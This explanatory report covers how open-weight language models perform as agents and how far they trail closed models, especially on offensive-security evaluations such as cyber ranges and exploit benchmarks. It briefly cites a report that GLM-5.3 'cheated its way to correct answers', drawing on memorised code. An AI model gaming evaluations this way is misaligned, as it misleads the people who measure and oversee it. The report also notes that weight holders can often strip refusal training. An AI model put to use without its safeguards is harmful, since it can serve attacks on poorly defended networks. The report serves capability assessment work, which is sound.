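# What open-weight AI models can do in multi-step agent systems

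## What are open-weight models, agents and scaffolds?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. People can use a closed model only through interfaces its developer controls, such as a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. Nearly all the models discussed here are large language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

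News reports often call open-weight models "open source". For AI, the phrase mostly refers to the weights, which is a narrower meaning than it has for ordinary software, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Developers usually don't release the training data and methods, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). So someone who has the weights can run and alter a model but generally cannot rebuild it from scratch.

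The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. It was several months in recent measurements. A model that is months behind can still do useful work, particularly when software splits the job into steps, supplies tools and checks the results.

### What the holder gains and the developer loses

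*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several benefits of open weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model privately, without sending data to the developer, and adapt it to their own tasks. They pay only for computing, and no provider can change or retire their copy.

The payments company Revolut already has 2,000 engineers programming with the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on its own servers, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Companies can also train open-weight models further. Xiaomi did this on a modest scale with Alibaba's small open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B to build Xiaomi-Lens-0, which marks the exact region of a picture that a user is asking about. The newly added parts make up under 2% of the parameters, according to IT之家's *小米开源 4B 多模态模型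 Xiaomi-Lens-0，为灵感球功能提供支持*.

A downloaded model has the benefit of permanence, because its provider can't later replace it. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September all API requests for its V4 Pro model would go to the newer V4.1 Flash. Systems built on the hosted V4 Pro then had a different model under the old name, while downloaded copies of V4 Pro were unaffected. IT之家's *小米 MiMo-V2.5-Pro 模型今日下线，替换为 V2.6-Pro 后将支持多模态理解* (2026) describes a similar switch by Xiaomi in October. In their reasoning mode, the replacement models ignore the user's setting for temperature, which governs how much chance enters the choice of each token. A system that relied on a low temperature for repeatable output would have needed rework.

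Holders can also try a task as often as they like, since no developer can cap their use or close their account, though each attempt uses computing power. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85, roughly seventy times as much, with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5. AISI based these estimates on the developers' advertised prices, and the cost on a holder's own hardware may be quite different.

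The largest models need substantial hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, and CafeF reports that running it takes a server with around eight specialised Nvidia processors. Many users therefore rent an open-weight model from a third party. In Russia, for example, MWS Cloud offers DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and processes the requests on its own infrastructure, according to CNews' *В GPT Model Hub от MWS Cloud стала доступна DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). Customers of such a service depend on the host rather than the developer, and the host can monitor their requests or stop offering the model.

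Developers lose control over a model as users gain it. AISI lists monitoring, classifiers that screen requests, banning particular users and withdrawing the model as safeguards that require control over access, so developers cannot apply them to copies on other people's machines. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. How much this loss of control matters depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it.

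Licences restore a little of the developer's control on paper. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is available under the permissive MIT licence (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Moonshot AI, by contrast, requires a separate agreement from any company that sells Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The French company Mistral requires a commercial licence from anyone offering its Large 4 model as a service (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*). These terms bind firms that a court can reach, but they do not stop a downloaded copy from running.

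### The leading families in late 2026

Five families of open-weight models matter most here. The table gives the newest flagship in each whose weights were public in early December 2026.

| Family and developer | Newest public weights | Details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM (Z.ai, China) | GLM-5.3 | Very large providers must undergo a security review | Xataka |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI, China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | About 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion active at a time | Metro Libre |
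| DeepSeek (DeepSeek, China) | V4.1 Flash, September | 552 billion parameters, 8 billion active when reading and 16 billion when writing | DeepSeek |
| MiMo (Xiaomi, China) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Flash, 22 September | Both handle images as well as text | IT之家 |
| Mistral (Mistral AI, France) | Mistral Large 4, 29 October | About 1 trillion parameters, 52 billion active at a time | news.at |

Total and active parameter counts differ because of a design called mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each token. This design reduces the computation needed to run a very large model, but the operator still has to store the whole model.

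The newest model in a family is not always open. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November without weights, saying it planned to release them after "completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). MiniMax, another Chinese developer, presented its M4 model on 3 December and also only promised to release the weights, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. Rankings within the list also call for some caution, because CafeF found in early November that the scores of the newest Chinese models came mostly from their own developers.

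### An agent at work on a failing test

A language model turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. An agent is a model run in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The scaffold, also called the harness, is the software that makes this possible. It supplies the prompts, tools, memory, checks and order of steps. Users can often swap the model or the scaffold without changing the other. For example, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a small Chinese open-weight model, works directly in OpenCode, Codex, Claude Code and several other scaffolds, according to IT之家's *面壁智能开源 MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B，在 AA-Index 中位列 20B 以下模型第一* (2026). Claude Code comes from Anthropic, whose own flagship models are closed.

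Suppose a small program splits restaurant bills. One of its tests divides €10.00 among three guests and checks that the shares add up to €10.00. The program returns three shares of €3.33, which add up to €9.99, so the test fails. The owner asks an agent to fix the program.

In turn 1, the scaffold assembles a prompt containing the task, standing instructions (repair the program, leave the tests alone) and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running the tests, with the format for using them. The model produces a few words in that format to request a test run. This request, known as a tool call, is only text until the scaffold acts on it. The scaffold recognises the format, confirms that its rules permit the action, runs the tests on an isolated copy of the program and collects the result, which shows 9.99 instead of the expected 10.00.

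*Turn 2.* The model retains nothing from the previous turn, so the scaffold sends it the whole record again, with the test result at the end. This growing record is the simplest form of an agent's memory. The model produces a call to read the file that calculates the shares, and the scaffold adds the file's contents to the record.

In turn 3, the model produces an edit that rounds every share up to the next cent. The scaffold makes the change and runs the tests again. Three shares of €3.34 come to €10.02, so the test still fails, and the new figure goes into the record.

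*Turn 4.* With that failure in its input, the model produces a different edit. The program now counts in cents, gives each guest 333, and gives the remaining cent to one of them. The shares are €3.34, €3.33 and €3.33, and the test passes.

*Turn 5.* The model produces a closing message with no tool call, so the scaffold needs a rule for when to stop. A crude rule ends the loop whenever the model reports that the job is finished, while a more careful one first reruns all the tests and continues the loop if any fail. Most scaffolds also need a limit on turns or spending, because a model can keep trying variants of a bad repair indefinitely.

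The test suite in this example is a verifier, meaning anything that distinguishes a correct result from a wrong one. In security work, a verifier can be a detector that registers when a program crashes. A second model can also serve as a verifier, though it will make mistakes of its own. A verifier catches only the errors it checks for. Suppose the model had given all the leftover cents to the first guest. The result for three guests would be the same as before, but with seven guests, one would pay €1.48 and the other six would pay €1.42. A test that checks only the sum would pass this split, so catching the error requires another test that no two shares differ by more than a cent.

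Task decomposition means splitting a long task into smaller ones that can be done and checked separately. If forty tests were failing across a dozen files, the record would soon fill with material irrelevant to the current repair. The scaffold might instead open a fresh record for each failing test and run the full suite after each repair, in case it has undone an earlier one. In the restaurant example, "make this test pass" is a better subtask than "find the cause", because running the test shows whether the subtask is done, whereas nobody can confirm a diagnosis until a repair based on it passes.

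Because the model rereads the record on every turn, the number of tokens it reads grows faster than the number of turns. If the first prompt takes 2,000 tokens and every turn adds 1,000, the model reads 2,000*n* + 1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* turns. That is 27,000 tokens for six turns and 1.89 million, or seventy times as many, for sixty. Providers reduce the cost with a cache, which keeps the part of the record that the model has already processed. Franzen gives DeepSeek's off-peak prices for V4.1 Flash as $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.003 per million from the cache. At those rates, the reading for sixty turns would cost about 28 cents without a cache, and about 1.5 cents if each token were charged at full price once and at the cache price after that.

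A token budget caps how much text a model may read and write during one attempt. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its shorter security tasks, with five attempts at each. It allowed 100 million for a run through a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent must carry out a chain of attack steps. AISI estimates that one of these ranges, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Setting the token budget is part of elicitation, an evaluator's effort to get the best performance from a model, as is improving its prompts and tools. AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and thinks its results probably slightly understate what these models can do.

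### The puzzle

With only one attempt and no tools, the model might have given the incorrect repair that rounds every share up, and a benchmark would have scored it as a failure. Inside the loop, the same model received the figure of €10.02 and then wrote a correct repair. A better model could have written the correct repair immediately and still failed if the scaffold misread its edit or ran out of budget.

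Published scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, show the first half of this pattern. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 36.8, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. With tools such as search and code execution, Claude scored 63.6 and DeepSeek 63.9, gains of about 7 and 27 points. This is a single exam, and looking things up may help far more on it than in other work, so these scores don't show that tools generally remove the gap.

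Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on their set of agent benchmarks but did not give users a better experience, which they attribute to Anthropic's better harness. They also report that Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their composite measure, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's surrounding products and largely to how poorly benchmarks represent real work. These are the impressions of one firm's analysts.

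The closed models kept a clear lead on complete jobs in at least one recent test, GDPx, which SemiAnalysis published in November. Its tasks cover fields such as finance, law and computer security. CafeF reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12% of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4% and GLM-5.3 2.7%.

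## How far do open-weight models trail the frontier?

Published estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models between three and ten months behind the best closed ones. Much of the spread comes from the choice of task and the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. In AISI's study, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a long one.

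### From benchmark scores to months

No single benchmark can track the lag for long. An easy benchmark stops separating models once they all score near 100%, and every open-weight model may score near zero on a very hard one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The gap in points on a given day is the best closed model's score minus the best open-weight model's score. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score.

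Three entries from Epoch AI's table of May 2026 illustrate the calculation. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, from 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. If these were the only models, Kimi K2.6 would have passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so it would match the closed frontier as it stood on 17 November, a lag of five months on its release day. The lag would then grow by a day every day until someone released a better open-weight model, and by 28 May it would be more than six months. Epoch smooths out these changes by averaging the lag over every day in the period it studies.

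The scores are estimates. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the one for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 150.8 to 161.4, so a difference of two points may be noise. To allow for this, Epoch draws many random samples from its benchmark results, recalculates the index for each sample and compares the models. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous, since a model that passes may well be the weaker of the two. Under this rule, the average lag between 1 January and 28 May 2026 was four months. The average was six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

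The gap over the same period averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At that pace, 8 points would equal a lag about twice as long as Epoch's headline figure. The tolerance for near ties probably explains much of the difference, because it shortens the lag in months but doesn't affect the gap in points.

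Epoch AI's figures don't show that open-weight models have fallen further behind since October 2025. Epoch then reported a gap of 7 points and a lag of around three months, or more exactly 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, for January 2023 to October 2025. It describes the 2026 lag as slightly larger, but four months is well inside that interval. The earlier study also averaged over levels of the index instead of over days. The point gaps are not quite comparable either, because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds results. Between the two editions, OpenAI's o3 went from 144 to 147 while GPT-5 stayed at 150.

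The lag also varies widely around these averages. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so the best public models may be less capable than the best that exist. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* tried to measure the second effect using eight private and nine public benchmarks. It found a lag of roughly 4–6 months on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months on the private ones. These figures are uncertain because they rest on only about 110 data points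 in all, but the longer lag on private benchmarks is consistent with Epoch's concern.

Narrower measures have given longer lags than the general index. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's computer security index, 6–7 months behind the frontier. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, includes a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photos of IKEA furniture during assembly. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on that test. The best scores had climbed from 28% to 80% in ten months, so at a steady pace a seven-month lag would mean a difference of about 36 percentage points.

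The lag can also be measured by the length of task that models can handle. METR, a nonprofit research group, developed a measure called the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research applied the method to 291 offensive security tasks with the help of ten professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus found that the horizon at 50% reliability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months. Since the lag equals one doubling time, the best open-weight model at any date could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model.

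More generally, if the horizon doubles every *D* months and the lag is *L* months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as open-weight models can. If the lag stays constant, so does this ratio, but the difference in hours keeps growing. Lyptus's horizons also depend heavily on the token budget. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from two million to ten million tokens.

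### Close on exams, far behind on long jobs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The table compares its percentage scores with those of another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three closed models. One of these is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and initially gave only to selected users for defensive security work.

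| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions at graduate level | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems with short answers | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
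| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| CTF-Archive | Security puzzles with a hidden answer to recover | 39.3 | about 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Building working attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

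Each task in the first three benchmarks is a single question with a single answer. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 is half a point ahead of Opus 4.8 and 4.1 points behind GPT-5.5, with a margin of error of about two points on each score. On the other two, both mathematics tests, every model scored between 95% and 99%. The last four benchmarks require long sequences of actions with tools, and the open-weight models are clearly behind on them. GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as Mythos Preview on PortBench and well under half as much on ExploitBench.

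Part of this contrast arises because percentages stop at 100. A model that scores 91% cannot trail by more than nine points, however good its rival is. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, have no such ceiling. CAISI uses them for its combined capability scale, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 has odds of about 10.6 to 1 and GPT-5.5 about 21 to 1, a factor of two. Mythos Preview's odds are 5.6 times GLM-5.2's on PortBench and 4.9 times on ExploitBench. This comparison is rough because scores on PortBench and ExploitBench include partial progress, but the gap on these long tasks is still larger after allowing for the ceiling.

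The gap may also be wider on PortBench than on GPQA Diamond because PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, while GPQA Diamond is public. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had created and considered uncontaminated. However, secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ExploitBench is public and shows a gap nearly as wide as PortBench's.

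The size of a gap in scores is also a poor guide to the lag in months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In security, where the table shows some of the largest differences, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. AISI describes the April advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest it has seen in security since it began testing. An open-weight model released two months later could therefore match February's frontier and still look far behind in the table.

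### Short tasks and a long attack

AISI's study allows a more direct comparison of short and long work, because both of its tests concern security. Its 70 narrow tasks cover skills such as finding flaws, analysing compiled programs and breaking encryption. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen are for people with a technical background and little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with 3–10 years' experience, and 8 for experts with more than 10 years' experience.

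On these tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. It matched them at all four levels of difficulty. AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Using the same data, Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) placed it between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5, which would allow a lag of up to about eight months. The matches with closed models did not change when AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the original budget.

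AISI's long test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step cyber range that simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The agent starts with initial access to the network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the security frontier even at release. DeepSeek's ranking fell much further than GLM's on this longer work.

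AISI treats the results from its ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that the record of steps doesn't show why. The model may have lacked the security skill for the next step, or it may have been unable to sustain a plan over such a long run. Better scaffolding might help a model that loses track of its plan, but it would do less for one that lacks the skill to carry out the step.

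The open-weight models were cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. A full run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The per-task figures exclude tasks that the weaker model solved only sometimes, where a user would have to pay for repeated attempts. The per-run figures don't account for how far the model got.

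AISI had measured lags of 6–10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the gap in security had narrowed by mid-2026. AISI does not predict that the gap will keep narrowing, and it notes that the result does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The study covers only security, and AISI says it does not support conclusions about other capabilities.

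The frontier was also advancing quickly as open-weight models approached it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security task that frontier models complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a lag of 4–7 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend and solved nearly all of the longest narrow tasks. A later open-weight model could therefore appear to match the frontier on such a suite only because the suite has no harder tasks.

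### One finish in ten attempts

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones range. In results that Help Net Security reported in May, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July, when a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI recorded one complete run in ten attempts within a limit of 100 million tokens. By then, four publicly released closed models had finished the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

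An open-weight model first completed this range in July, about three months after the first frontier model did so in April. Judged by the average step reached, Kimi K3's lag was somewhere between three and eight months. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Mythos Preview, from April, averaged at least 19.2, because it completed all 32 steps in six of its ten runs. Kimi K3 was therefore still behind a model from April, but ahead of Opus 4.5 from November, whose level GLM-5.2 had matched.

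A first completion reflects a model's best run, not its average performance. If Kimi K3 averaged exactly 17 steps over its ten runs, it completed 170 in total. One run completed all 32 steps, so the other nine averaged about 15, less than half.

The date of a first completion also depends on how often someone tries. If a model finishes a run with probability *p*, its chance of finishing at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that finishes 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs, and an 87% chance in forty. One success in ten runs doesn't reliably establish a 10% success rate, because the exact 95% interval for the true rate extends from below 1% to about 44%.

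Which measure is more useful depends on the user. One success is enough for someone who can repeat a run cheaply and recognise success, but someone who wants to hand over a job and rely on the result needs a high average or, better still, a high rate of complete runs. The joint assessment concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if directed to and given initial access. It also noted that the range has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the goal.

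Kimi K3 did less well at exploit development than on the range. It scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the same assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. The benchmark's highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached that level for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it for 20 on average.

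### The autumn results

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. By the company's own figures, it matched the best closed models at finding software vulnerabilities but was well behind at building working attacks. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes as a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On the tests of building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 tasks in the six-hour ExploitGym, against 247 for Mythos 5. Self-reported results should be treated with caution, but Z.ai had little reason to invent the unfavourable ones.

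Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as strong at building complete attacks autonomously, like Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. It also reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks on an internal Anthropic benchmark, where GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

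Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it competes with Z.ai and had restricted access to Mythos Preview on the grounds that such abilities would spread. But Z.ai's own score of 54.4% on ExploitBench also supports the finding. It is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although the two tests may have used different settings.

By that comparison, GLM-5.3 reached the level of an April model in August, a lag of about four months. Barry's estimate for the same model is longer, at 6–7 months. His index combines several benchmarks, and he may have counted the lag to mid-October, when he published, which would add two months compared with counting to the model's launch. The general ECI figure of four months and the security figure of 6–7 months come from different models and periods, so they cannot show that open-weight models are weaker in security than elsewhere.

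The security company Irregular tests longer attacks with CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage scenarios in simulated networks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a scenario. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never a whole scenario. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the first closed model to make this kind of progress was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Kimi K3 was released about seven months after GPT-5.2, while the gap between first completions on The Last Ones was three months. The lag therefore differs considerably between these two tests of long security work, even when it is measured from first success to first success on both.

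GLM-5.3 then completed three of 13 scenarios at least once each, which Irregular called its strongest result for an open-weight model. Like Kimi K3's one complete run, this result shows what the model can do at its best but gives little indication of how often it succeeds. Help Net Security reports that during the runs the model coordinated work across several machines and wrote and repaired its own tools. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, about 80% of the successful runs examined drew on code the model had memorised.

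Irregular also gave Kimi K3 a third, harder set of tasks, in which it searched for flaws in real software without a set target. The model made progress but produced no verified result. Irregular attributes the remaining gap with closed models more to reliability and efficiency over long runs than to missing security knowledge. This includes how well the model recovers from setbacks and turns partial progress into a finished result. This is one company's judgement from its own tests. It fits the second of AISI's two explanations for why GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, that the model could not sustain a plan for long enough, but AISI's data cannot confirm it.

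## Why do small differences per step grow in long tasks?

A long task succeeds only if all the steps it depends on succeed, so small differences between models compound from step to step. The simplest version of this argument assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never repairs an error. The chance of getting through *n* steps is then *p*^*n*.

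To find the length at which success falls to one half, set *p*^*n* = 0.5 and take logarithms. This gives *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*).

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

When the error rate per step, *e* = 1 − *p*, is small, ln(*p*) is close to −*e*, and the half-success length is about 0.69/*e*. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length. On a test of 200 one-step questions, a model with a 98% success rate per step would get about 196 right and a model with 99% about 198, a difference that chance could easily produce. On a single task of 200 steps, the first model would succeed about 2% of the time and the second 13%. A one-point gain increases the half-success length far less when the success rate per step is lower. For example,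 going from 80% to 81% raises it from 3.1 steps to 3.3.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents 105 command-line tasks, most with six segments, in which each segment is designed to need results from the one before. A run ended at the first segment it failed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a segment 88% of the time on average, and the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. At those rates, the chance of passing six segments in a row is 47% for Sonnet 5.5 and 16% for GLM-5.3-Flash. These two figures are calculated from the averages, so they illustrate compounding but don't test whether the rate is constant. Across all the tasks, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 40% of runs, compared with 47% for Sonnet 5.5 and 20% for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna. The models ran at different reasoning settings, which limits this comparison.

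A model can also get far into tasks that it seldom finishes. At 98% per step, an agent completes 43% of a 100-step task on average before its first error, but finishes the task only 13% of the time. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports a similar gap for several mid-ranking models, whose average credit for partial progress was 20 to 50 points higher than the share of tasks they solved.

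Steps need careful counting because an agent can write fifty independent commands as one script. Huang and colleagues define a task's depth as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent needs one result to choose the next command. Of the machine-generated tasks from earlier datasets that their test model could solve, 94% needed three turns or fewer. Deeper tasks had lower pass rates even after the researchers controlled for the amount of work. Once they accounted for depth, the number of turns an agent actually took did not help predict pass rates. Depth is therefore probably a better estimate of *n* than the length of an agent's log.

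### A running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail at long tasks even when given the plan and the knowledge they need. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out known steps, which the paper calls execution. The main experiment used seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, four from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and three from Google's Gemma3 family. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

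All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models went many more turns before reaching it than smaller models that were just as accurate on the first turn.

Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant *p*. The cause could be the growing record or the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, the large open-weight models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy dropped as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and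 colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, in which models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out reasoning before each answer, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest two reasons: reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may weaken the tendency to continue the pattern, and the record omitted reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn's reasoning started fresh. Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, could add over 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 added 2,176, far more than any other model tested.

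Adding up numbers is much simpler than real agent work. As a rough check, the team read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. Later work with other tasks has found related effects. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on GPQA Diamond with wrong answers already in the conversation. When the models answered incorrectly, they repeated one of those wrong answers more than 75% of the time. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), code models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did worse after seeing their own failed program than after starting again without it, but the difference disappeared at 7 billion.

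Deleting errors from an agent's record can help when the errors affected nothing outside it. Sinha and colleagues found that showing the model only the most recent turns helped on a task of this kind. But if an agent writes a wrong value into a file, the value stays there after the mistake is deleted from the record, and the agent no longer has a reason to go back and fix it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) studied this situation and found that deleting the errors hurt performance.

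### Hard steps and bad runs

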